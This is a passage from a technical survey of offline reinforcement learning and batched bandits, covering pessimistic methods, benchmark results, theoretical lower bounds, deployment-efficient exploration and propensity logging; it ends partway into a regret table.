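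The Bayesian approach looks even better if the learner can correct its choice after deployment. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) tests this on a bandit with data on only one of two arms. A Bayesian agent lost slightly when the unknown arm was worse, because it tried that arm briefly, but gained clearly when the unknown arm was better. A strongly pessimistic agent never left the known arm. The result doesn't apply to a single irreversible choice, because the agent couldn't return to the known arm.

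### What pessimism guarantees

The proof for LCB works for any arm, not just the best one. If the confidence bounds hold, LCB's choice is worse than any given arm by at most twice that arm's confidence radius. As Rashidinejad and colleagues point out, LCB therefore does nearly as well as any arm the dataset covers well.

The same reasoning applies to the logging policy, which chooses each arm about as often as it appears in the data. Averaging the bound over all the arms, weighted by their shares of the data, limits the shortfall to

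2√(K·ln(K/δ) / 2N).

This formula doesn't contain C*, so the guarantee holds even if the best arm is missing from the data. It works because the logging policy rarely chose the arms with wide intervals, so those arms contribute little to its average reward. For the clinic, the weighted calculation gives a shortfall of at most 0.09, whatever B's true mean is.

Greedy and UCB have no such protection. If B's mean is 0.3, they reduce the clinic's success rate from about 60% to 30%. Sentenac and colleagues note that the logging policy is often the one already in use, and that a replacement must not perform worse. They describe a dataset with many pulls of every arm except one. Given a single choice, UCB picks the arm with few pulls, even if several of the others are known to be good.

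This protection is similar to the one a conservative bandit learner gives its baseline, but LCB provides it without further trials. The guarantee is a strong reason to use LCB if an operator must not lose what it already has, but a weaker one if the operator has good evidence that its neglected options are better.

All of these guarantees require the rewards in the data to come from the same distributions that the learner will face. If the clinic's doctors gave A mainly to healthier patients, A's average overstates how well it works for everyone else. Having a thousand records then makes the problem worse, because they narrow the interval around that overstated average and make LCB more likely to choose A.

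LCB's choice is also only as good as the best well-tested option, so it may be poor if the clinic has thoroughly tested only poor treatments. With more rounds, the learner could test B and find out how good it is. If the learner has to choose a sequence of actions from the same kind of record, even small errors in its estimates can build up from one step to the next.

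## Learning a whole policy from a fixed dataset

A hospital that plans a whole course of treatment from its records faces the clinic's problem at every visit. Each treatment also changes the patient's later condition, so its estimated value depends on estimates for the treatments that follow. Offline reinforcement learning has to stop errors from building up as each estimate relies on later ones.

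### How a lucky result spreads backwards

Most methods learn an action value Q(s, a), which is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. For each recorded step, with reward r and next state s′, they move the estimate towards

r + γ·max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all actions a′ in the next state. The maximum picks the action with the highest estimate, which is often an action whose estimate is too high.

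Suppose a course of treatment has three steps. At each step, the usual treatment always earns 0.5 and appears in the records 1,000 times. Ten rare treatments appear once each, and each earns 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 0. The choice at one step doesn't affect the next, and γ is 1. The best policy gives the usual treatment at every step and earns 1.5. But there is an 84% chance that, at every step, at least one rare treatment earned 1 in the records. In that case, the learner works backwards from step 3 as follows.

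| Step | Learner's estimate from here on | Best possible | What the learner's policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The gap between the estimate and what the policy earns grows from 0.75 at the last step to 2.25 at the first. This gap can also make the learner choose wrongly between options it seems to know well. If the doctor could end the course at the start for a certain reward of 1.6, that would be the best choice, but the learner would reject it because it estimates that continuing is worth 3. The errors can be much larger in longer tasks. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 0.1 at every step adds up to 10.

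Neural networks make this problem worse. A table has no entry for an action that nobody recorded, but a network estimates its value by extrapolating from other actions. The error in that estimate is called extrapolation error. If the action is a dose or a motor force, there are infinitely many unrecorded actions, and the maximum is taken over all of them.

An online learner would correct these errors by acting on them. It would give the lucky treatments to the next patients, and each treatment's average would fall below 0.5 after a mean of four more tries. About 2.5 treatments per step are lucky, so about ten more courses would remove most of the overestimate. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) trained two learners on simulated robots with the same algorithm and the same stream of data, but only one of them chose the actions.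 The other did much worse because it could not test its own mistakes by acting on them.

### Subtracting a penalty at every step

One remedy is to apply the LCB rule at every step of the backward calculation. Chen and colleagues describe this algorithm, VI-LCB, for problems small enough to fit in a table. It counts the records n(s, a) of each action in each state, estimates the transition probabilities P̂, and repeats the update

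Q(s, a) ← max{r(s, a) + γ·Σ P̂(s′ | s, a)·V(s′) − b(s, a), 0},

where the sum is over next states and V(s′) is the highest action value in s′. The penalty b(s, a) is large when there are few records. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), and Hoeffding's inequality gives a penalty of order

1 / ((1 − γ)·√n(s, a)).

In the treatment example, only the rewards are uncertain, so the penalty can be the confidence radius for 33 averages, √(ln(33/δ) / 2n). With δ = 0.05, the penalty is 1.80 for a treatment with one record and 0.06 for one with 1,000. No rare treatment then scores above 0.1 at any step. The usual treatment has values of 0.44, 0.89 and 1.33, working back from the last step. Ending the course is worth 1.6, so the learner correctly ends it. Without that option, it would give the usual treatment throughout.

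The penalties also add up across steps, which is why the value of 1.33 is 0.17 too low. If the bounds hold, the learner's loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. The learner can therefore choose a mediocre policy over a good one if the records are slightly sparse at many of the good policy's steps.

A sharper penalty takes into account how much the value of the next state varies. If all the likely next states are about equally good, an error in their probabilities hardly matters. With this penalty, VI-LCB finds a policy within ε of the best from a number of records of order

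S·C* / ((1 − γ)³ε²),

where S is the number of states and C* is the coverage coefficient from the previous section. No method has a better worst-case rate, up to logarithmic factors. The simpler penalty, which Rashidinejad and colleagues analysed first, gives a bound with (1 − γ)⁵ instead. For ten states, C* = 2, γ = 0.9 and a permitted loss of 0.5 out of a possible 10, the two bounds are 80,000 and eight million records, ignoring constants.

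The sharper bound depends on the number of actions only through C*. With 10,000 states and 100 actions, the model has ten billion transition probabilities, but if C* is 2, γ is 0.9 and the permitted loss is 1, the bound is of order 20 million records. The learner can leave most of the probabilities unknown because the penalty keeps it away from the actions they describe.

### Methods for neural networks

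Counting records doesn't work for camera images or continuous movements, since almost every state occurs only once. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers developed several substitutes for counting, which are now used mainly as baselines.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers the values of actions that the current policy favours and the data don't support. In the notation of Chae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the network minimises

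α·(average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + prediction error.

The prediction error is the average squared difference between the network's value for a recorded action and its target. If the network could set every value separately, the first term would lower Q(s, a) by

(α/2)·(π(a | s)/β(a | s) − 1),

where π and β are the probabilities of the action under the learner's policy and the logging policy. Suppose α is 0.02 and there are two actions. If the policy chooses the rare one 90% of the time and the logging policy chose it 1% of the time, its value falls by 0.89, while the common action's value rises by 0.009. An action that never appears in the data has no prediction error to hold its value up, so the value keeps falling for as long as the policy uses the action. The drawback is that the penalty also distorts the values of well-recorded actions, and Chae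 and colleagues note that CQL's policies become overly cautious.

Another approach restricts the policy instead of the values. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup's batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) trains a second network to imitate the recorded actions. It draws a few candidate actions from this network, adjusts each one slightly and picks the one with the highest value, so the maximum ranges only over actions similar to those in the data. TD3+BC, from 2021, does this more simply by choosing a policy that maximises

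Q(s, π(s)) − λ·(distance between π(s) and the recorded action)².

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from the same year, evaluates only recorded actions. It estimates what the better ones achieve and gives them more weight when it imitates the data.

It is hard to choose how close the policy should stay to the data when good actions are rare. A small λ lets the policy drift towards overrated actions, while a large λ makes it copy the mediocre majority. Distance from the recorded actions can also be misleading. If half the recorded drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the action closest to all of theirs is to drive straight into it. Chae and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to artificial data with four clusters of actions and found that it peaked in the middle, where there were almost no data. Newer methods therefore often use flow models, which turn random noise into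 actions and can represent several separate clusters.

Their own method, FAC, uses a flow model to keep the policy near the data and to estimate how common an action is. It penalises an action's value only if the action is rarer than a threshold. To test whether this helps, they drew up to 50 candidate actions at every step and took the one with the highest value. If the values are accurate, more candidates should improve the choice. FAC's performance held steady as the number of candidates grew, while performance fell markedly for FQL, an earlier method that keeps the policy near the data without penalising values.

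The same problem arises when developers tune a language model on a fixed set of human preferences between pairs of responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones, and uses the KL divergence to keep the tuned model close to the original. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that this penalty is too weak. Suppose the original model gives a response with probability 0.1%, so the data hardly cover it, and tuning makes that response certain. The KL divergence is only 6.9, the logarithm of 1,000, whereas the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the probability ratio itself, is 999. Their chi-squared preference optimisation adds this stronger penalty with a small change to the DPO formula. Its guarantee requires the data to cover the responses of only one good policy, as with C*,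 instead of those of every policy the tuning might produce. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) extends the argument to models that generate N responses and return the one with the highest estimated reward. As N grows, this procedure increasingly selects responses that the reward estimate overrates, and a chi-squared penalty again prevents the resulting decline in quality.

### Benchmark scores in 2025 and 2026

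Researchers compare offline methods mainly on two collections of simulated tasks, D4RL from 2020 and the harder OGBench from 2024. The table gives success rates in percent for D4RL's mazes, which a four-legged robot must cross, and for ten groups of OGBench tasks. The TD3+BC and CQL scores come from Chae and colleagues, and the rest come from *ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026). Neither comparison includes BCQ.

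| Method | Year | D4RL mazes | OGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the data | – | 17.2 | 2.8 |
| CQL | 2020 | 50.6 | – |
| TD3+BC | 2021 | 27.3 | – |
| IQL | 2021 | 57.2 | 23.4 |
| ReBRAC | 2023 | 78.7 | 31.0 |
| FQL | 2025 | 83.5 | 43.6 |
| FAC | 2026 | 85.3 | 50.2 |
| ReBRAC-v2 | 2026 | 90.2 | 74.8 |

*What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes D4RL as saturated since 2024. On OGBench, ReBRAC-v2 had a large lead over the next-best method, which scored 52.3. It achieved this with the same principle as TD3+BC, maximising value while staying near the data, but used a flow model for the policy, larger value networks and a carefully tuned training schedule. When Tarasov and Katzschmann removed the terms that pull sampled actions directly towards the recorded ones, its average score on six tasks fell from 63.7 to 7.4. Retuning what was left raised it only to 18.7.

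Progress is uneven across tasks. ReBRAC-v2 scored 72.2 at steering a simulated humanoid through large mazes, where no competing method exceeded 14.9. But it scored only 8.3 at moving two cubes, where another method reached 40.1, and Tarasov and Katzschmann have no conclusive explanation for this. On 185 further OGBench tasks, ReBRAC-v2 averaged 40.6. *Generative Value Classifier* (2026) reports 48% on the first task of the largest puzzle and 10% on tasks with three cubes, so the hardest parts of the benchmark are still far from solved.

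Small differences in reported scores are weak evidence that one method is better than another. Chae and colleagues reported an OGBench average of 60.3 for FAC, but Tarasov and Katzschmann got 50.2 when they reran it with the released code and settings. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that papers often use different benchmarks and protocols, which makes direct comparison difficult.

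A more serious objection is that many of these results aren't fully offline. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues point out in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (2025) that researchers often train many versions of a method, test them in the simulator and report the best, without counting the tests. Tarasov and Katzschmann are open about doing this. They tried about 600 configurations on six tasks, then for each group of tasks tested 16 settings with four training runs each, or 64 policies. ReBRAC-v2 still led by 74.1 to 54.2 on the 40 tasks they didn't use for these choices, so the tuning doesn't explain its lead. But a hospital couldn't test 64 policies on patients to find the best settings.

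Jackson and colleagues propose counting every test episode used to choose a policy. They train 20 versions of each method, draw eight at random, and let a UCB rule choose among them within a fixed number of episodes. No method did consistently well on all nine datasets. ReBRAC was best for at least some test budgets on five datasets, and IQL on four. Methods that learn a model of the environment never beat plain imitation outside the locomotion tasks. A few extra tests sometimes led to a worse choice, because some policies with a lower average occasionally scored very highly. CQL performed so poorly for its complexity that they left it out of their combined algorithm.

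### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

A high benchmark score also doesn't prove that a method learned from the rewards. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards, then trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot called the hopper had to move forward as fast as possible without falling. Policies trained on the wrong rewards often did much better than the policy that had collected the data, and some even beat policies trained on the true rewards.

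Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with bias in the data. A pessimistic learner gives low values to actions that might lead outside the data, even several steps later. In effect, it solves a constrained MDP in which the constraint is to stay within the data. They call this tendency the survival instinct. The data are biased because each recording stops when the hopper falls, so the longest recordings come from the most successful runs. A learner that tries to stay within the data therefore learns to stay upright.

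The effect can outweigh even a reversed reward. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ is 0.99, and good hopping earns −0.5 per step after the reversal. Hopping forever is then worth −50, but a fully pessimistic learner values the unknown future after a fall at −100, the lowest possible total. This works only if the learner treats the future after a fall as unknown, so when Li and colleagues used wrong rewards, they removed the final transitions of runs that ended in a fall. Otherwise the learner would have seen falling as a way to stop losing reward.

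The effect mostly disappears when the data lack this bias. In the half-cheetah task, where a two-legged robot runs, every recording lasts 1,000 steps, and training with wrong rewards generally produced policies no better than imitation. On hopper data collected by many different policies, training with wrong rewards also produced worse results than training with true rewards, because a policy could stay within the data and perform either well or badly. More varied data, which researchers usually prefer, can therefore make a learner more dependent on correct rewards.

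Li and colleagues suggest also training each method on wrong rewards as a control. If a method scores 90 with the true rewards and 80 with every reward set to zero, most of its score comes from pessimism and the choice of data, and only the ten-point difference is evidence that it can use rewards. Without this control, a benchmark may rank methods by how strongly they stay within a favourable dataset.

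The survival instinct can also be useful for safety. In another experiment, Li and colleagues deleted every recorded step that had a safety cost and ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The resulting policies usually had low costs and performed about as well as the best specialised safe methods, except on tasks that involved moving in a circle. But the bias in real records may favour harmful behaviour. If a hospital's longest records belong to patients who didn't recover, an algorithm that favours staying within the data could learn to choose treatments that keep patients ill.

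### When good data are not enough

The bound in VI-LCB's guarantee grows with the number of states, which is enormous for camera images. In ordinary prediction, a model can learn from far fewer examples than there are possible inputs if it can represent the true function and the data cover the model's features well. These conditions are not enough for this in offline reinforcement learning.

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, describe each state and action by d features. They assume that the values of every policy are linear in these features and that the data cover all directions in feature space as evenly as possible. For a task with H steps, any algorithm may still need a number of records of order

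(d/2)^H

just to estimate the value of a given policy to within a constant error. With eight features and 20 steps, this is about a trillion.

The construction makes a tiny reward grow at every step. Suppose the data at each step cover four states, each with a different feature equal to 1 and the other three equal to 0. A fifth state, in which nobody has recorded an action, has all four features equal to ½. Because values are linear in the features, the fifth state is worth half the sum of the other four, or 2v if each of those is worth v. If every recorded state leads to the fifth state of the next step, a recorded state is worth twice as much as one a step later. After 20 doublings, an average reward of one millionth at the end becomes a value of about 1 at the start.

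Most of that value comes from rewards in the unrecorded states, and the only trace of it in the data is the tiny average at the end. If each reward is 1 or −1, distinguishing that average from zero takes about a trillion records. The same mechanism amplifies ordinary estimation errors. Wang and colleagues show that a standard method, which fits a linear model to each step in turn, is right on average in such problems, but its variance grows exponentially with the number of steps.

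This example would be easy if the data included the fifth states, since there are only about a hundred states. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) therefore assumes much better coverage. In its problem, no policy would visit any state-action pair more than 16 times as often as that pair appears in the data. The learner also knows that the correct value function is one of two candidates. Even so, any algorithm needs at least on the order of S^(1/3) records to find a good policy, where S is the number of states. With 10³⁰ states, this is on the order of ten billion records. The problem is hard because the data also contain states that no policy can reach. The learner can't tell which states these are, and they create false patterns that hide how the reachable states behave.

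Records collected by running a policy contain only reachable states. Foster and colleagues prove a second bound for this case, using states that are reachable but very rare at some steps. If the number of states is large enough, the number of records needed can grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ) or with the coverage coefficient C, which here must cover all policies. The bound is weak when coverage is good, because it grows like 2^(C/32). That is four records for C = 64, but about 2.5 billion for C = 1,000 if the other quantities are large enough.

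These worst cases rule out a general guarantee based only on good coverage and a sufficiently flexible network, although the benchmark results show that many tasks are far easier. Existing guarantees require additional conditions, such as data that closely match the policy in question, or a class of value functions that also contains the result of a one-step lookahead from any of its members. Adding a single function to the class can break the second condition, so a larger network isn't necessarily safer.

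If a learner could return to the recorded states and try actions from there, as in a simulator, the conditions in Foster and colleagues' first problem would be enough for it to find a good policy from a manageable number of trials.

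## Planning exploration when only a few deployments are allowed

An operator with a fixed dataset can often collect more data but can't change the policy at will. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives recommendation, teaching and medical systems as examples. A new policy must pass internal tests before release, which takes time, but once released, it may quickly gather data from a large population. The number of policies that can be deployed is then a tighter limit than the number of trials.

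### Bandits with a few batches

Clinical trials work this way, with doctors treating patients in groups because results can take months. *Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) divides the T rounds of a bandit problem into M batches. The learner sees the results of a batch only when that batch ends. With two arms, the learner follows these steps.

1. In every batch except the last, pull both arms equally often.
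2. After each of these batches, compare the confidence intervals. If one arm's lower bound is above the other's upper bound, pull that arm in all remaining rounds.
3. If neither arm has won by the last batch, pull the one with the higher average throughout it, because the learner can never use what it would find out by exploring.

With well-chosen batch lengths, the worst-case regret is of order

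T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))),

up to logarithmic factors. The table applies this formula to 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Batches | Exponent | Regret | Rounds at which batches end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 464 | 464; 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 193 | 193; 2,683; 10,000 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 136 | 136; 1,585; 5,412; 10,000 |
| No limit | 1/2 | 100 | after every round |

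The batches have to grow quickly. If the learner has explored for t rounds without finding a winner, the gap between the arms is probably no more than about 1/√t, since a larger gap would have separated the intervals. If the next batch ends at round t′, the learner loses at most about t′/√t by then, so it keeps the loss to about a by setting t′ = a√t. The first batch has length a, because the gap could be as large as 1. The batches then end at a, a^1.5, a^1.75 and so on, with each batch halving the distance between the exponent and 2. The last batch must end at T, which gives the formula for a.

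With M batches over T rounds, the regret exceeds √T by a factor of T^(1/(2(2^M − 1))). Each extra batch roughly halves the exponent. The factor is about 1.6 for a million rounds with four batches and for a trillion rounds with five. Squaring the number of rounds therefore requires only one more batch to keep the factor about the same, so about log log T batches are enough to keep it small.

Equal batches do much worse. With three equal batches, the first has 3,333 rounds. If one treatment always works and the other never does, about 1,667 patients receive the useless one before anyone sees a result, compared with about 97 when the first batch has 193 rounds.

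Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extend the method to K arms by dropping arms that fall clearly behind, which multiplies the regret bound by about √K. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, even if it chooses the length of each batch after seeing earlier results. In their simulations with three arms and 50,000 rounds, the method with four batches performed nearly as well as the ordinary UCB rule.

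A learner needs more batches to match UCB on easy problems, where UCB's regret grows only logarithmically. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives an algorithm whose regret bound with M batches is about T^(1/M) times UCB's. For 10,000 rounds, that factor is 22 with three batches and 2.8 with nine. About log T batches reduce it to a constant, and Gao and colleagues proved that no learner can match UCB's logarithmic regret with many fewer.

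Even so, using only a few batches can save a lot of time. Perchet and colleagues consider a study that measures infections six months after treatment. With their batch lengths it would take 1.5 years, whereas UCB2, a variant of UCB that switches arms less often, could need 56 batches and 28 years. UCB2 usually had lower regret in their simulations, but for some numbers of patients their method with five batches did better than UCB2 with about 50. However, the learner can't drop a treatment in the middle of a batch, even if it is doing badly.

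### Why sequences need more deployments

In an MDP, unlike in a bandit problem, the learner has to reach a state before it can sample there. In *Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Tarbouriech and Lazaric (2019) compare this to moving a single pollution-measuring station between many sites.

Suppose a task has 100 steps, and at each step one of two actions continues the attempt while the other ends it. In a million episodes, a policy that acts at random gets about 20 steps in at best, since 2^20 is roughly a million. The next policy can repeat those 20 steps and act at random from there, so the learner needs about five deployments. Larger deployments hardly help, because a thousand times more episodes would add only ten steps to each.

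Huang and colleagues prove a similar limit for linear MDPs, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d features. If the number of episodes per deployment is polynomial, the learner needs H deployments for a task with H steps, up to a logarithmic factor. If every deployed policy has to be deterministic, it needs on the order of dH, because such a policy can explore only a few directions at a time. Giving each user a policy drawn at random from a set can therefore greatly reduce the number of deployments. Huang and colleagues describe the same difficulty in medicine, where patients may leave if the first stage of a treatment doesn't work, and the hospital then gets too little data on the later stages.

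For problems that fit in a table, *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows that about H + log log K batches are enough for near-optimal regret over K episodes. Before each batch, the algorithm discards every policy whose upper bound is below the best lower bound. It then deploys a mixture of the remaining policies, chosen so that the data will cover all of them reasonably well. The theorem mainly describes how regret grows with K, since with ten states, two actions and ten steps, its extra terms exceed the largest possible regret until K is around 10^17, ignoring constants.

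Practical work on the problem began with neural networks. *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "deployment efficiency" for how few policies a learner uses to collect data. Its algorithm, BREMEN, starts with a random policy and repeats these steps.

1. Deploy the policy and collect 100,000 or 200,000 steps of data.
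2. Train several neural networks on all the data so far to predict the next state.
3. Train a new policy to imitate the one just deployed.
4. Improve the new policy on simulated runs in the learned models, using small updates that keep it close to the data.

BREMEN learned to control four simulated robots with five to ten deployments. SAC, a standard algorithm that can change its policy after every step, needed at least 100,000 deployments, although it learned from fewer steps of data. Under the same deployment limit as BREMEN, SAC and several offline methods often made no progress.

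Few practical algorithms have followed this example. *A Tutorial* (2025) notes that, under certain conditions, about log T policy changes are enough in theory for T samples, yet current algorithms make almost one change per sample. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026) also considers that an update may be unsafe. It represents possible updates as edges in a graph, each with an estimated value and a risk, and looks for the best number and timing of updates.

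### Exploring before the reward is known

A deployment can also be wasted if the designers later change the reward. For example, they may reward a delivery robot for speed, find that it drives too close to people, and have to collect new data for a revised reward. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by collecting data that can be used with any reward.

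1. For each state and step, set a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. Use a standard algorithm to learn policies that get there.
2. Collect data by repeatedly picking one of these policies at random and taking a random action on reaching its target.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities from the data.
4. When the designers supply a reward, compute the best policy for it in the estimated model.

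The algorithm can ignore states that every policy is very unlikely to reach, because they hardly affect any policy's value.

With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and a permitted loss of ε, learning for a known reward takes on the order of SAH²/ε² episodes. Jin and colleagues prove that learning for every reward takes at least on the order of S²AH²/ε². For ten states, two actions, ten steps and ε = 0.5, these come to 8,000 and 80,000 episodes, ignoring constants. The extra factor of S arises because a learner with a known reward needs only the average value of the next state, while one preparing for any reward needs the probability of each possible next state. At these rates, collecting the larger dataset takes fewer episodes than learning separately for each reward once the designers try more than about ten rewards. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows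 that there is no corresponding penalty in the worst case for linear MDPs.

Jin and colleagues' method doesn't save deployments during exploration, because its first step changes the policy many times. Huang and colleagues show that their deterministic-policy method also works without a reward, using the same number of deployments, on the order of dH.

### One fixed policy designed from old data

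Sometimes the operator can release only one exploration policy. If the learner knows nothing about the environment, this is nearly hopeless in long tasks. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove that any policy fixed in advance may need on the order of

A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

episodes. With two actions, 20 steps and at least 21 states, that is about a million divided by ε². A fixed policy can't use what it finds at step 20 to reach step 40. Starting from a policy that is already nearly optimal doesn't remove the exponential growth either.

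An old dataset can help because it shows the learner how to navigate part of the environment. In *Policy Finetuning in Reinforcement Learning via Design of Experiments using Offline Data*, Zhang and Zanette (2023) use such a dataset to design a single exploration policy.

1. Count how often the dataset contains each transition from a state and action to a next state.
2. Build a model of the environment from the transitions with at least Φ records. Redirect all others to an artificial dead end, which has no reward and no exit.
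3. Run an exploration algorithm inside this model, with a bonus for actions it has seldom tried there. Save the policy from every simulated episode.
4. Deploy a mixture of the saved policies, picking one at random for each real episode.
5. When the reward is known, use the new data to re-estimate the model, still with the dead end, and compute the best policy in it.

The bonus in step 3 is optimistic and the dead end is pessimistic. Suppose a hospital robot has thousands of records of moving between the wards and the pharmacy, but only five of going through the basement door. With only the bonus, the robot would head for the basement, where it has the least data. It might map the basement gradually if it could change its policy along the way, but a fixed policy has to specify in advance what to do behind the door, and five records are too few to plan from. If the robot were only pessimistic,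 it would stay on its most familiar routes, where it has little left to learn. When the two are combined, the basement door leads to the dead end, which offers no bonus, so the robot spends its episodes on the less familiar moves between wards.

The threshold Φ is 6H²·ln(12HS²A/δ), or about 7,850 records in the ten-state example with δ = 0.05. It doesn't depend on ε, because planning a route requires less precision than choosing the best policy. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues use the same idea. On the order of H² records are enough to estimate a transition's probability to within a factor of e^(1/H), and over H steps these errors multiply to a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. The learner can therefore predict roughly how often a policy will visit each state, and it gets the remaining precision from the new data.

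The final policy is within ε of the best policy in the model with the dead end after on the order of H²S²A/ε² new episodes. If the old data cover every transition well, the best policy in that model is also the best in the real environment. If there are no old data, every first action leads to the dead end, so the learner finds only the action with the highest immediate reward. With partial coverage, getting within ε of the best real policy takes a number of old records that grows like C*/ε, where C* is the coverage coefficient. For a purely offline method, the number grows like C*/ε² when ε is small. Halving ε therefore doubles the old data required instead of quadrupling it, and the amount of new data doesn't depend on C*.

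The pessimism here prevents wasted episodes but doesn't prevent injuries. A staircase where the robot has fallen 10,000 times counts as familiar, and the learner explores without a reward signal that could penalize the falls. A reviewer would have to remove harmful actions before release, though with a single fixed policy there is only one policy to review.

### What a log must contain

Every deployment also produces data for whoever designs the next policy. To make these data useful, the operator should log the situation, the action, the reward and the probability with which the policy chose that action. Inverse-propensity weighting uses this probability, called the propensity, to estimate how a different policy would have done. It divides each reward by the propensity p and multiplies it by the probability π that the new policy would choose the same action:

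estimated value = (1/n)·Σ (π/p)·reward,

where the sum is over all n decisions. An action chosen with probability p appears in only a share p of the relevant decisions, and dividing by p makes up for this on average.

Suppose a news site has 5,000 younger and 5,000 older visitors. It shows headline B to younger visitors with probability 0.1 and to older ones with probability 0.01. Of the 500 younger visitors who see B, 200 click, and of the 50 older ones, 10 do. The plain average is 210/550, or 0.38, which is too high because younger visitors click more often and make up most of those who saw B. To estimate the click rate of a policy that always shows B, each younger visitor's click gets a weight of 10 and each older visitor's a weight of 100. The estimate is (200 × 10 + 10 × 100)/10,000 = 0.30, the click rate the site could expect if everyone saw B.

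The weight of 100 makes the estimate noisy, since one more click by an older visitor would raise it by 0.01. If the site showed B to every visitor with probability 0.01 and the click rate were 0.3, the standard error for 10,000 visitors would be 0.055. With a probability of 0.1, it would be 0.017.

If the site had never shown B to older visitors, no weight could make up for the missing data. The log would look the same whether all of them or none of them would have clicked, so B's overall click rate could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.70. More data of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range; that would require an assumption, such as that older visitors behave like younger ones.

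The weights multiply over a sequence of actions, so if a new policy takes three actions in a row that each had probability 0.01 under the logging policy, the weight is a million. Xiao, Lee and colleagues note that the variance of such estimates can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Their lower bound also rises when the logging policy favours some actions, because 1/p, where p is the probability of the least likely action, replaces the number of actions at each step. With two actions and three steps, this factor is 8 if the policy chooses both equally often and a million if it chooses one of them 1% of the time.

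### Planned randomness and its cost

A little deliberate randomness in one deployment can therefore avoid the need for a separate trial later. Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 patients before it can next change its policy. If it always gives drug A, it will have learned nothing more about drug B by the next review. If it gives B to a random 1%, it will have about 100 results, enough to estimate B's success rate to within about 0.10 with 95% confidence. It can also use the log to compare many rules for choosing between the drugs, including rules nobody had thought of at the time.

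Gathering this information means giving some patients the worse drug. If A cures 60% and B cures 50%, giving B to 100 patients means ten fewer recoveries on average. Giving it to 500 patients, or 5%, would mean 50 fewer and would narrow the margin of error only to about 0.04. The number of lost recoveries grows in proportion to the number of random choices, while the error shrinks only with the square root of that number.

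If the hospital drops B once it is clearly worse, it avoids further losses but collects no data on any later improvement in B. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) bounds the average loss over a series of deployments in an environment that changes occasionally. The bound assumes a minimum sampling probability for every state and action. A hospital can't meet that condition for a drug it believes is dangerous, because it has to set that drug's probability to zero. It then can't learn from its own records whether that belief was wrong.

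## Moving from logged data to live learning

Offline-to-online learning starts from a fixed dataset and then continues by acting, as when a hospital with old records keeps learning from new patients. Sentenac and colleagues ask how a bandit learner should behave when it has m old samples and T rounds to come. If T is 1, the learner has no later round in which to use what it learns, so it makes sense to follow the pessimistic LCB rule. If T is a million, LCB may stay with a mediocre arm throughout, while the optimistic UCB rule would find a better one. For some T in between, UCB should become the better choice.

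### Two measures of regret

The right time to switch depends partly on what the learner is trying to match. Suppose the old data contain mᵢ pulls of arm i, whose true mean is μᵢ. The logging policy picked arm i a share mᵢ/m of the time, so its average reward was

μ₀ = (m₁μ₁ + m₂μ₂ + … + m_Kμ_K) / m.

If the learner now pulls arms a₁, …, a_T, its regret against the best arm is T·μ* − [μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_T)], as before. Its regret against the logging policy is the same expression with μ₀ in place of μ*.

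Suppose 900 past patients received drug A, which has a true success rate of 0.6, and 100 received drug B, which has a rate of 0.7. The logging policy's average success rate, μ₀, is then 0.61. Giving A to the next 1,000 patients results in a regret of 100 against the best arm but only 10 against the logging policy. Giving them all B results in a regret of 0 against the best arm and −90 against the logging policy.

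Sentenac and colleagues derived worst-case bounds for UCB and LCB on both measures. The table shows these bounds for ten arms and 1,000 logged pulls, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the balanced data, every arm has 100 pulls. In the skewed data, one arm has 991 and the other nine have one each.

| Old data | New rounds | UCB, against best arm | LCB, against best arm | UCB, against logging policy | LCB, against logging policy |
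|---|---|---|---|---|---|
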